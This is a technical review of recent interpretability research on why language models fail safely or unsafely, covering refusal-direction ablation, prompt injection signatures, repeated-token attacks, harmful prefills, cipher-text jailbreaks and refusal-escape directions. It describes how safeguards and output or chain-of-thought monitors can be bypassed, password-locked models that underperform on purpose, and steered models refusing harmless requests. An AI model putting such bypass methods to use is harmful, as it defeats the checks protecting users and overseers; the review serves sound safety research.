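A forward pass ends after a few dozen layers, but a model writing a long answer runs thousands of passes, each using what the earlier ones produced. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tracked small differences both through the layers and from pass to pass in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. They always took the most probable token, so any difference between two runs had to come from their small change to the prompt's embeddings or from rounding.

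Within a single pass, the difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. Attention and the MLPs enlarged it. Normalisation reduced it by removing the part that lies along the vector and scaling down the rest when the vector was large. In the middle layers, the difference was almost exactly proportional to the size of the nudge (the fitted exponent was 0.993), until the nudge became so small that rounding error dominated. The layer-by-layer pattern was the same in a second model, Phi-4-mini. This pattern fits poorly with Fernando and Guitchounts's results in Llama 3.1 8B, where the stream drifted back after an early displacement but not after a late one, though the two studies disturbed different models in different ways.

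Across tokens, about 90% of the pairs of runs followed one pattern. At first both runs produced the same text, and the difference between their activations could shrink. Then one run produced a different token, which became part of the input for everything after it, and the two texts quickly diverged.

Jaca and colleagues tested what carries the difference forward by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With a very short window, they separated almost at once. With a medium window, they stayed together because the model filled the window with the same new tokens in each run before the altered prompt could change any of them. With a long window, they separated, but later than with the very short one. This is good causal evidence that attention carries the disturbance from the prompt to the later text.

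It is less clear whether the behaviour is chaotic. In a chaotic system, nearby paths separate exponentially. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to their data, but most of the fits were poor because the separation came in jumps. A small, lasting difference between paths would produce the same jumps if the model eventually reached a near-tie between two tokens.

The study also provides little evidence about safety, because it counts any change of wording as a divergence. Two refusals that begin with different words diverge just as much as a refusal and a set of instructions for a weapon. A safety version of the experiment would use harmful requests and count how often a nudge turns a refusal into compliance. The result also raises a problem for the claim that output checks miss such failures. The two texts are identical, and therefore equally safe, until the hidden difference has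 an effect, which then appears in the text.

Near-ties matter again in Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. Jones replaced the usual choice of a single token with a blend, the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, and fed it back to the model as its next input. This makes each step a smooth function of the last, so its derivative is available exactly. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, it is

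$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature, $J$ the derivative of the network, and $\Sigma_p$ the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's own next-token probabilities. If one token is almost certain, $\Sigma_p$ is close to zero and differences die out, however sensitive the network is. If several tokens compete, $\Sigma_p$ is large and differences can grow.

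In fifteen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, temperature and steering moved this loop between repeating text and chaos. In the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, both behaviours occurred when the steering vector's length was about 6% to 8% of a typical activation's. Jones then reran this model, changing only how requests were grouped into batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 repeating ones. The same weights can therefore be stable or unstable depending on how someone runs them. Jones distinguishes this loop from ordinary generation, in which the model feeds back one definite token and its context keeps growing.

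### The shape of activations under attack

Other researchers have studied what is unusual about the activations that unsafe inputs produce. This work does not measure sensitivity, because the researchers do not perturb the inputs or activations.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, examined six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters under indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document the model is asked to use. They treated the last token's activation from each prompt as a point, so thousands of prompts formed a cloud. They then linked every pair of points closer than some distance and gradually increased that distance. As the distance increased, points joined into clusters, and chains of links closed into loops that later filled in. They used persistent homology to record the distances at which these changes happened.

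Prompts with hidden instructions gave clouds whose points joined up at larger distances. In five of the six models, the clouds also had fewer loops, and the remaining loops generally lasted longer. In Llama 3 70B, the number of loops rose at some layers and fell at others. Fay and colleagues call the pattern topological compression and also report it in two models they trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The name is a little misleading, because the points are further apart than usual and distinct states do not collapse into one.

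A classifier using these measurements perfectly distinguished clean clouds from attacked ones in all six models. However, each cloud contained 4,096 activations, while a monitor in use has to judge one prompt at a time. The test clouds must also have shared prompts with the training clouds, because each kind had 64 clouds, or over 260,000 activations, drawn from a dataset of about 62,000 examples.

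Simple linear classifiers did nearly as well on single prompts. In Mistral 7B, three of them scored between 87% and 99.5% at the first layer and at least 99.5% from the eighth layer on. The model has done little processing by the first layer, so high accuracy there suggests that the classifiers partly detect the extra instruction in the text itself. The rest of the signature could have the same origin, since inserting assorted commands into a set of documents makes the set more varied.

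The most useful result for safety comes from Fay and colleagues, who compared attacks by what the model did with the hidden instruction. They measured how evenly activations spread out around each prompt in the middle layers. Attacks that the model refused gave a narrower spread, while attacks that it carried out and attacks that it ignored both gave a wider spread than clean prompts. A successful attack therefore resembles a harmless failure by this measure, which limits its use as a warning sign. Because the comparison is between different prompts, it also can't establish whether the wider spread helps an attack succeed or merely accompanies it.

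*At the Edge of Understanding*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, counts the features that a prompt activates. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for a concept that a person can recognise. Prompts unlike the training data, including jailbreaks and prompts with subtle typos, activated more features than usual, many of them irrelevant to the prompt.

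Typos raise the number of active features, which makes that count harder to use as a safety signal, because a misspelt question about cooking is unusual without being dangerous. It is also unclear whether the extra features reflect a change in the model or a limit of the autoencoder. An autoencoder learns from typical activations, so it may need more features to approximate an unusual one even if the model is processing the prompt normally.

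*At the Edge of Understanding* goes beyond correlation by testing a fine-tuning method that pulls the model's activations back towards their normal pattern. It reports that the method made models much more resistant to adversarial attacks and preserved their general reasoning. This is what one would expect if the extra features help jailbreaks succeed, but fine-tuning changes many things in a model at once, so the improvement could come from some other change. Switching off the extra features during a jailbreak, without changing the weights, would be a cleaner test.

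### Refusing to write fake news while planning it

Tong, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CoT is Not the Chain of Truth*, come closest to linking a measure of stability with unsafe behaviour. They asked three reasoning models, Llama-8B, Qwen-4B and Qwen-8B, to write fake news, and labelled the reasoning each model wrote before its answer. Some models worked out in their reasoning how one might write the story, then refused in their answer.

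The paper's headline figure, that roughly 80% of reasoning chains were unsafe even when the model refused, combines cases in which the model refused after unsafe reasoning with cases in which it complied. It therefore doesn't show what share of refusals followed unsafe reasoning. A chain-of-thought monitor could read the unsafe reasoning, since the model had written it out, so only a check confined to the final answer would miss it.

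For the internal analysis, Tong and colleagues looked at the softmax step in each attention head. If $p$ is the list of attention weights, the effect of a small change in the scores is

$$J = \text{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf{T}}$$

Their stability measure is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a change. It peaks at 0.5 when a head splits its attention equally between two tokens, and falls to about 0.02 for a 99-to-1 split and 0.01 when the head attends evenly to 100 tokens. So the measure is high mainly when a head is nearly tied between a few tokens. Unlike a Lyapunov exponent for the whole stack, it doesn't capture whether later layers enlarge the change. Two other measures track whether the most sensitive direction stays the same across prompts and whether a few directions account for most of the head's response.

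Safe reasoning was associated with lower sensitivity, more consistent directions and a more concentrated response. The contrast was strongest in a few heads within three consecutive layers, which the paper calls safety-critical. The position of these layers varied with writing style when Qwen-4B received direct requests, although the paper describes it as consistent across styles. The critical layers were 32 to 34 for the original style, 27 to 29 for BBC style, and 21 to 23 for *New York Times* style. A mechanism that governs safety would presumably not move by eleven layers because the writing style changed.

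In an intervention experiment, Tong and colleagues started from prompts that had led to safe reasoning and altered the attention scores of the critical heads in whichever direction made each measure worse. The rate of safe outcomes fell as the change got larger, and fell further than when they altered the same number of randomly chosen heads.

The way they scored safety weakens this as evidence that instability causes unsafe behaviour. They trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe cases using the final-layer activations of a model running normally, then applied it to the altered activations. It may therefore have misclassified activations that were unusual but not unsafe. The experiment shows that disturbing these heads changes the final layer in a way that the classifier labels unsafe, but not whether the disturbed models would have written more fake news.

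## Failures traced to a specific internal mechanism

A chatbot asked to repeat one word many times may eventually write something unrelated instead. Few other failures have such a complete internal explanation. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT's unrelated text could include passages memorised from its training data, which made this a security flaw. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to a few neurons and prevented it by changing them.

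### How a repeated word passes for a first token

The explanation starts with the attention sink that usually forms at the first token. Yona and colleagues worked out how Llama 2 creates it:

1. In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so the token attends mostly to other tokens. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself. This leaves it with a distinctive vector, and a single neuron can separate first tokens from all others perfectly.
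2. In the MLP of the next layer, two neurons respond to this mark and add very large values to the token's vector.
3. Heads in later layers attend heavily to any token with such a vector.

The first step detects a token that attends only to itself, rather than detecting position directly. In a long run of the same word, each token attends mostly to copies of itself, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector. The first layer's output is then almost what it would be for a first token, so the two neurons fire and later layers treat the repeated words as sinks.

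Yona and colleagues also proved a general version of this. Take a text with $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token, and compare it with a text that contains that token once and nothing else. As $n$ grows, the final vector of the long text converges to the final vector of the one-token text. For a single attention layer, the difference between the two is at most

$$\frac{2\,k\,r\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

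where $r$ is the length of the longest token vector and $\delta$ depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. The proof relies on dilution. Suppose all tokens have the same score. A ten-token instruction gets half the attention when ten copies follow it, 1% when 1,000 copies follow it, and 0.25% when 4,000 do. The rest goes to the copies, so the instruction has almost no influence on the result. The proof extends to deeper networks because each layer can stretch a difference only by a limited factor.

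In one form of instability, distinct internal states collapse into one. The model's final vector for "repeat this word" followed by a thousand copies of the word becomes nearly the same as its final vector for the word alone, even though the model should respond very differently to the two inputs.

The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give the number of copies needed to create false sinks in a real model. In the experiments, that number ranged from about 450 in Llama 1 to about 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some words didn't create false sinks in Llama 2 at any number of copies tested. The theorem covers every word, so these may need more copies, but Yona and colleagues suspect other factors are involved. They also found that the first layer's exact behaviour was specific to Llama 2, although the other models they examined had similar sink neurons.

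### Removing the false sinks

Yona and colleagues tested this explanation by setting the sink neurons to zero in Llama 1, 2 and 3 and in Mistral 7B. This shrank the unusually long vectors for both the repeated words and the real first token, which is good causal evidence that the same neurons produce both. Zeroing the neurons would be a poor fix, though, because models seem to depend on their ordinary sink to produce fluent text.

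Their narrower patch records a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where the value should be normal, and copies it to every later position, including the tokens the model generates. The first token remains a sink, and no other token can become one.

The patch had little effect on five standard benchmarks in the three models Yona and colleagues tested. Llama 2 gained slightly on four of the five, while Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points on all five. The largest change was a 1.8-point loss for Llama 1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, which seems fair for Llama 2 and a little generous for Mistral. To show that the repair works, they give sample outputs rather than a success rate.

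A developer could instead block requests that contain long repetitions, but this would leave the underlying fault in place. Yona and colleagues showed that some inputs without exact repetition activate the same neurons. They acknowledge that their own patch is also incomplete. It prevents the neurons from amplifying the collapsed state, but the attention layers still fail to distinguish one copy of a word from thousands.

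This case supports the first two steps of the argument better than most. Distinct states collapse, neurons amplify the result, and intervening on those neurons changes what the model writes. The link to actual harm is less certain, because Yona and colleagues can't explain how false sinks lead a model to reveal training data. Their main example of a leak is also weak. Given a repeated word, Pythia-12B produced a passage about 3D printing, which they matched to a web page in its public training data. But the two passages describe the same steps in different words, and a model trained on many pages about 3D printing could have written something similar without memorising any of them.

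Output checks can catch this failure as it happens, since anyone who reads the answer can see that the model has stopped repeating the word. But earlier tests missed the vulnerability, presumably because few testers had thought to request endless copies of one word. Nasr and colleagues discovered it without examining the model's internals, two years before anyone had a full internal explanation. The explanation then helped identify other inputs with the same effect and a place to intervene, neither of which the outputs alone had provided.

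### A formula for when output turns bad

An instruction's share of attention also shrinks in ordinary conversation as the model adds its own text. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) use this decline to predict when a model will switch from good output to bad. They represent good output by a vector $B$ and bad output by a vector $D$, each the average of the model's second-to-last-layer activations over six sample phrases. For a question about the shape of the Earth, $B$ comes from phrases that call it round and $D$ from phrases that call it flat.

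They then reduce the whole transformer to a single attention head. The head computes a weighted average $c$ of everything in the conversation so far, and the model produces good output as long as $c \cdot B$ is greater than $c \cdot D$. Each piece of good output adds another $B$ to the average. This would normally make more good output likelier, but if $B \cdot D$ is greater than $B \cdot B$, a context full of $B$ favours $D$. The model then tips after $n^*$ good outputs:

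$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i \left(P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D\right) e^{P_i \cdot B/T}}{\left(B \cdot D - B \cdot B\right) e^{B \cdot B/T}}$$

The result is rounded up to a whole number. The $P_i$ are the vectors of the conversation before the good output begins, and $T$ is a constant set by the scaling of attention scores. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation favours good output, and the denominator measures how much each additional $B$ shifts it toward bad output. If the numerator is negative, the output is bad from the start.

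Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with the two-dimensional vectors $A = (0.4, -0.3)$ for the user's prompt, $B = (0.8, 0)$ and $D = (0.9, 0.5)$. The table shows how other content $C$ in the conversation changes the formula's prediction for these vectors when $T = 1$.

| Conversation so far | $n^*$ before rounding | Good outputs before the first bad one |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ twice | 2.00 | 2 |
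| $A$ twice and $C = (0.2, 0.2)$ twice | 0.14 | 1 |
| $A$ twice and $C = (-0.2, -0.2)$ twice | 3.34 | 4 |

The tipping point $n^*$ comes earlier when content points towards $D$ and later when it points away. In principle, a developer could therefore monitor $n^*$ during a conversation and add text that points away from $D$ when it gets too low.

$B \cdot D$ can exceed $B \cdot B$ only if the vector $D$ is longer than $B$. If the two had the same length, the formula would predict that a model either tips immediately or never does, so delayed tipping depends on a difference in length. But normalisation rescales each vector before an attention block uses it, so it is doubtful how well the raw lengths represent what the model computes.

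Johnson and Huo tested whether the formula could predict if tipping would be immediate or delayed in 18 cases, which combined six small models (124 to 410 million parameters) with three topics. It was right in 16 of the 18 cases, and in 15 of the 16 left after they excluded two close to the boundary. A rule that always predicted immediate tipping was right in 13 of the 18, or 72%. A method with that accuracy would get at least 16 of 18 right by chance about 9% of the time. Even that calculation treats the cases as independent, although they share topics and some of the models are closely related.

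The measure of success also overlaps with the prediction. At the token level, Johnson and Huo count a model as having tipped when its activations are closer to $D$ than to $B$, as measured by the same dot products the formula uses. In a more independent check, human readers and Anthropic's chatbot Claude labelled 704 generated sentences as good or bad. In 16 of 18 cases, the labels agreed with the dot products about whether bad output appeared. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" is correct, but its vector resembles those of sentences that call the Earth flat.

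"Bad" output in this check included anything incorrect, off-topic or repetitive as well as anything harmful. Models this small often produce text like that, and none of the six resembles a modern chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. For evidence about larger systems, Johnson and Huo point to a test in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts were harmful. They had no access to that model's activations, so they could only argue that the pattern of its failures was compatible with their formula. (Johnson co-founded a firm that advises on AI deployment, which the paper describes as not directly related to the work.)

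Huo and Johnson's later paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), replaced the single head with a model of many attention layers and referred to the earlier version's "massive over-simplifications". In the new model, each layer adds more of the original prompt to every position, so deeper networks tip later. The model correctly separated immediate from delayed tipping in 19 of 21 cases, including three from a 12-billion-parameter model, though the cases are still unevenly divided between the two classes. Huo and Johnson also removed the MLPs and normalisation from GPT-2 and found that it still fell into repetition. This shows that attention alone can produce repetition, but a trained model could become repetitive for many reasons once those components are removed.

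Tipping occurs in these models when the average $c$, moving gradually towards $B$, crosses a line. This is closer to a thin margin than to high gain, because no small difference is magnified along the way. Tipping also produces bad text, which an output check can read. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) points out that a response can start out fluent and correct, so users may not check it until the harm is done. That is a good reason to check the whole response, but a filter can do so without the activations.

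*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long reasoning before an answer can weaken the refusal signal in a model's activations, which may weaken refusals. But the effect of reasoning may differ between models. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that one model's written reasoning helped sustain its refusals.

### Following a failure through layers and steps

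Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, looked for internal patterns that hallucinations and successful jailbreaks might share, rather than starting from a particular mechanism. They trained probes to score seven kinds of activity at each step of a model's answer. Five support or constrain the answer: registering the question's conditions, recalling facts, combining them, calculating, and following rules. The other two are committing to an answer and verifying it.

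They used the scores to calculate two measures for each answer. For the first, they checked whether attention and the MLP in each layer moved the support scores in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1), and averaged the results. For the second, they divided the answer's average verification score by its average commitment score. The table compares correct answers with complete hallucinations in four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

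| Model size | Agreement between attention and MLP: correct → hallucinated | Verification relative to commitment: correct → hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −0.70 → −0.50 | 9.06 → 1.28 |
| 3B | −0.50 → −0.95 | 6.47 → 1.18 |
| 7B | −0.57 → −0.63 | 1.78 → 0.59 |
| 14B | −0.56 → −0.60 | 2.47 → 0.72 |

Hallucinated answers had much less verification relative to commitment in every model. Agreement between attention and MLP was lower for hallucinations in three models, though only slightly in two of them, and higher in the smallest. Both measures were lower for hallucinations in four other Llama and Qwen models. The paper also combines several timing measures into one score, but its evidence for that score is inconsistent. The score is reportedly higher for hallucinations at every model size in the main results, but slightly lower in the robustness analysis.

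The verification result is less informative than it appears because Ding and colleagues trained the probes on labels generated by rules, not on steps where someone had identified a model as really verifying an answer. The rules were based on the type of task, the part of the answer and whether the answer turned out to be correct. A probe could therefore learn to detect signs of a correct answer instead of verification. Its score would then be lower for hallucinations whether or not the model did any less checking. The probes matched their training labels almost perfectly, which shows only that they learned the rules.

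For the safety test, Ding and colleagues gave three of the models 300 pairs of harmful requests, with a jailbreak added to one request in each pair. The jailbreak turned a safe refusal into at least partly unsafe compliance in 22% of pairs for the 1.5B model, 15% for the 3B model and 13% for the 7B model. In the two larger models, the clearest internal difference between these pairs and the rest was a shift in the layer where the commitment score peaked. The effect was moderate, about 0.64 standard deviations.

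In a parallel test with misleading reasoning prompts, the strongest effects were around three standard deviations. But each was the largest of many measures, and the 3B model's was based on only nine pairs in which the answer changed from right to wrong.

Ding and colleagues designed each misleading prompt to disrupt one of the seven activities so they could test whether the method located the cause of a failure. The largest internal change occurred in the intended activity 15% to 17% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The method could therefore detect that something had changed but could rarely identify which activity the prompt had targeted.

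The internal changes that accompany unsafe answers may only reflect the text being processed. The researchers recorded activations while each model wrote its answer, and activations for harmful instructions would differ from those for a refusal even if the model hadn't written the text itself. A better test would compare activations before the first word of the answer, or change the commitment score directly and see whether the refusal changed.

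Ding and colleagues correctly argue that a label such as "unsafe" can't explain how a failure developed. But they identified every failure in the study by evaluating the model's output, so the study has no cases that an output check missed. They also tried to use the internal measures to repair failures, with modest results. The largest improvement they report for the 1.5B model was a drop in failures on reasoning tasks from 76% to 71%.

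## Experiments that alter internal states and observe safety behaviour

Ding and colleagues mostly recorded activations during unsafe answers. Other researchers have altered activations to see whether the answers change. Much of this work builds on a 2024 study of refusal.

### Removing and adding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls whether a chat model refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the template tokens, which come after the instruction and mark where the model's turn begins. For each layer $l$ and template position $i$, they subtracted one average from the other:

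$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for harmful instructions and $\nu$ is the average for harmless ones. The difference between them gives one candidate vector per layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on a further 32 instructions of each type and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

To remove the direction from an activation $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it, where $\hat r$ is $r$ rescaled to length 1:

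$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

If $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the dot product is 2, so $x' = x - 2\hat r = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat r$. They removed the component along $\hat r$ from every token's activation at every layer. To add the direction, they added $r$ to every token's activation at the layer $r$ came from.

The results held in all 13 open models tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

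Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, this raised the share of successful attacks on Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. Llama 2 7B reached only 23% with its default system prompt but 80% without it, so the edit alone didn't determine behaviour. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities could miss the edit, though a refusal benchmark would reveal it.

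"A single direction" means that one direction is enough to control refusal in these models, not that only one exists. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because a request is unclear. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. Researchers still use the difference in means on newer models, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026).

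### What the intervention proves

Because the prompt stayed the same, these experiments are good evidence that the state along this direction can control refusal. They don't show that refusals fail this way in ordinary use, where failures may have other causes. To explain an actual failure, researchers have to find the same internal change in a model that nobody has tampered with, then reverse it and see whether the failure disappears.

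Arditi and colleagues took the first of these steps with an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They tested only one suffix, on 128 requests to one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This resembles the dilution of an instruction in a long text, but length alone can't explain it because random text had much less effect. A stronger test would restore the refusal direction with the suffix still in place.

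The intervention also doesn't test instability, because the push is large. Since $\nu + r = \mu$, adding $r$ moves an average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Even a stable network could change its answer after a push that size. Tiny nudges like those Islam and colleagues used are a better test.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first observed that leaving out the template tokens after a harmful request lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

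They then compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template that follows it. The comparison was informative when a model made a mistake, either accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly resembled other harmful requests, but at the end of the template they resembled requests that the model accepted. Refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the end of the request, and requests that the model refused at the end of the template. Harmfulness therefore seems most visible at the end of the request, and refusal a few tokens later.

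Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one could make models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction did so up to 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

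To show that the directions do different things, they followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

| Direction added to a harmless request | Effect on an ordinary reply | Effect on the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model usually complies | The model usually answers "No" |
| Harmfulness | More refusals | More answers of "Certainly" |
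| Refusal | More refusals | The answer generally stays "No" |

A direction that only made the model more negative couldn't have made it answer "Certainly" more often. This control makes it unlikely that the two directions are just noisy versions of each other.

Distinguishing the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal matters for jailbreaks because different attacks affected them differently. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. When a model complies even though its harmfulness signal stays high, this is a case of hidden content, because the activations contain evidence of harm that the model's behaviour doesn't reflect.

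Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Both judged only the request. Among jailbreaks that had succeeded on Qwen2, the detector flagged 75% of persuasive rewordings, while Llama Guard flagged 18%. But the detector flagged only 54% of jailbreak templates, while Llama Guard flagged 91%.

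Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of those requests hardly changed.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

A model's opening words also influence whether the rest of its answer is safe. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models they came from, which had no safety training. They measured the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities, $p$ and $q$, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

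$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the chat model gives a refusal opening a probability of 0.99, the base model gives it 0.10, and both give the remaining probability to the same single alternative. The divergence is then about 2.2. It is zero if the models agree. On harmful answers to 330 requests, the divergence for Llama 2 and Gemma was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mostly changed how the answers began.

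Making a model without safety training begin its answer with a refusal is nearly enough to make it look safe. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but only 2% when Qi and colleagues made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma 7B base model, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. When the researchers began the chat models' answers with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

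Qi and colleagues attribute this to what models encounter in training. People who write example answers rarely begin one with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training seldom penalises it for continuing one.

Fine-tuning can quickly undo this shallow protection. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two training steps, 76% after four and 88% after six. Fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most.

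This is a form of sensitivity, since a few tokens can determine the content of the hundreds that follow. But the effect occurs through the generated text, as in the diverging answers that Jaca and colleagues studied, and Qi and colleagues measured output probabilities rather than activations. An output filter can check both the opening and the rest of the answer. Ordinary refusal benchmarks can still miss the weakness before release, because the model generates its own opening in those tests.

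Information about harm can remain in the activations even after the model has begun a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this information is much easier to read at inserted copies of the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn than at the tokens the model generates. A monitor that reads only the generated tokens could therefore miss it. The paper also reports that the signal at the inserted tokens becomes clearer as the harmful answer gets longer.

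Training can also extend the protection further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one on how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The staged method also made models more resistant to harmful openings.

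### Harmful requests in an altered alphabet

In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety training still works when a request keeps its meaning but looks very different. In their main experiments, they replaced each letter with another according to a fixed rule. They used fine-tuning or examples in the prompt to teach models to work with the altered text, then converted the answers back to ordinary text before judging them.

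| Model and adaptation | Harmful answers, ordinary text | Harmful answers, altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned without harmful examples | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned with 10% harmful examples | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned with 10% harmful examples | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, examples in the prompt | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, examples in the prompt | 0.0% | 12.0% |

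The models often kept most of their ability on altered text. The Llama 3 model trained with some harmful examples solved 64% of mathematics problems in altered text and 63% in ordinary text. Two newer Claude models returned empty refusals to all the altered prompts, which Li and colleagues attribute to filtering by the provider.

An output filter that can process only ordinary text could miss these answers, because the model also writes them in the altered alphabet. Li and colleagues reversed the substitution to read the answers, and a filter could do the same. Reading activations is therefore only one way to detect such answers.

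To find out why refusal failed, Li and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B to distinguish harmful requests from matched harmless ones in ordinary text, then applied the probes to altered text. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. In layers 16 to 20, the AUC was about 99% for ordinary text and 80% for altered text. In the first eight layers, it was about 50% for altered text.

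The lower figure could mean that the model represents harmfulness less distinctly in altered text. It could also mean that the model represents harmfulness along a somewhat different direction in altered text, so a probe trained on ordinary text detects it less well. Training a probe on altered text would help to tell these explanations apart.

Li and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the internal difference affected the model's answers. While the model answered a harmful request in altered text, they replaced activations in its early MLPs and middle-layer attention blocks with those from the same request in ordinary text. Harmful answers fell from 52% to 2% in the model fine-tuned without harmful examples, and from 68% to 8% in the model trained with some.

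This patching experiment comes closer to explaining an actual failure than removing the refusal direction does, because the failure occurred without any tampering with the activations and patching them mostly removed it. However, the patch carried over the request's topic and ordinary wording as well as its harmfulness, so the model may have refused because it was partly processing the familiar version of the request. Li and colleagues report no control for this, such as a patch from a harmless request in ordinary text or one that transfers only the harmfulness component. Their main text still describes causal tests as future work.

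The patching result supports the claim that the difference in internal state causes the failure. It only weakly supports the claim that the failure happens because the harmfulness signal is faint, and it doesn't establish instability. If harmful and harmless requests had moved closer together inside the model, that might count as a partial collapse, but the transferred probes can't show that they had. The network may simply have learned to refuse one form of text and not another.

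### Refusal-escape directions

A jailbreak has to change the model's decision without changing the harmful meaning of the request. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, describe this mathematically. Let $g$ be the direction in which a small change to the input most strongly moves the model from refusing to answering. Let $P_U g$ be the part of $g$ that would also change how the model interprets the request's harmful meaning. The refusal-escape direction is what remains:

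$$R = g - P_U\, g$$

If $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and only the first coordinate affects the harmful meaning, then $R = (0, 0.8)$. An attacker could move along $R$ to push the model towards answering without changing the harmful meaning. If $R$ were zero, no small change that preserved the meaning would affect the decision, to a first approximation.

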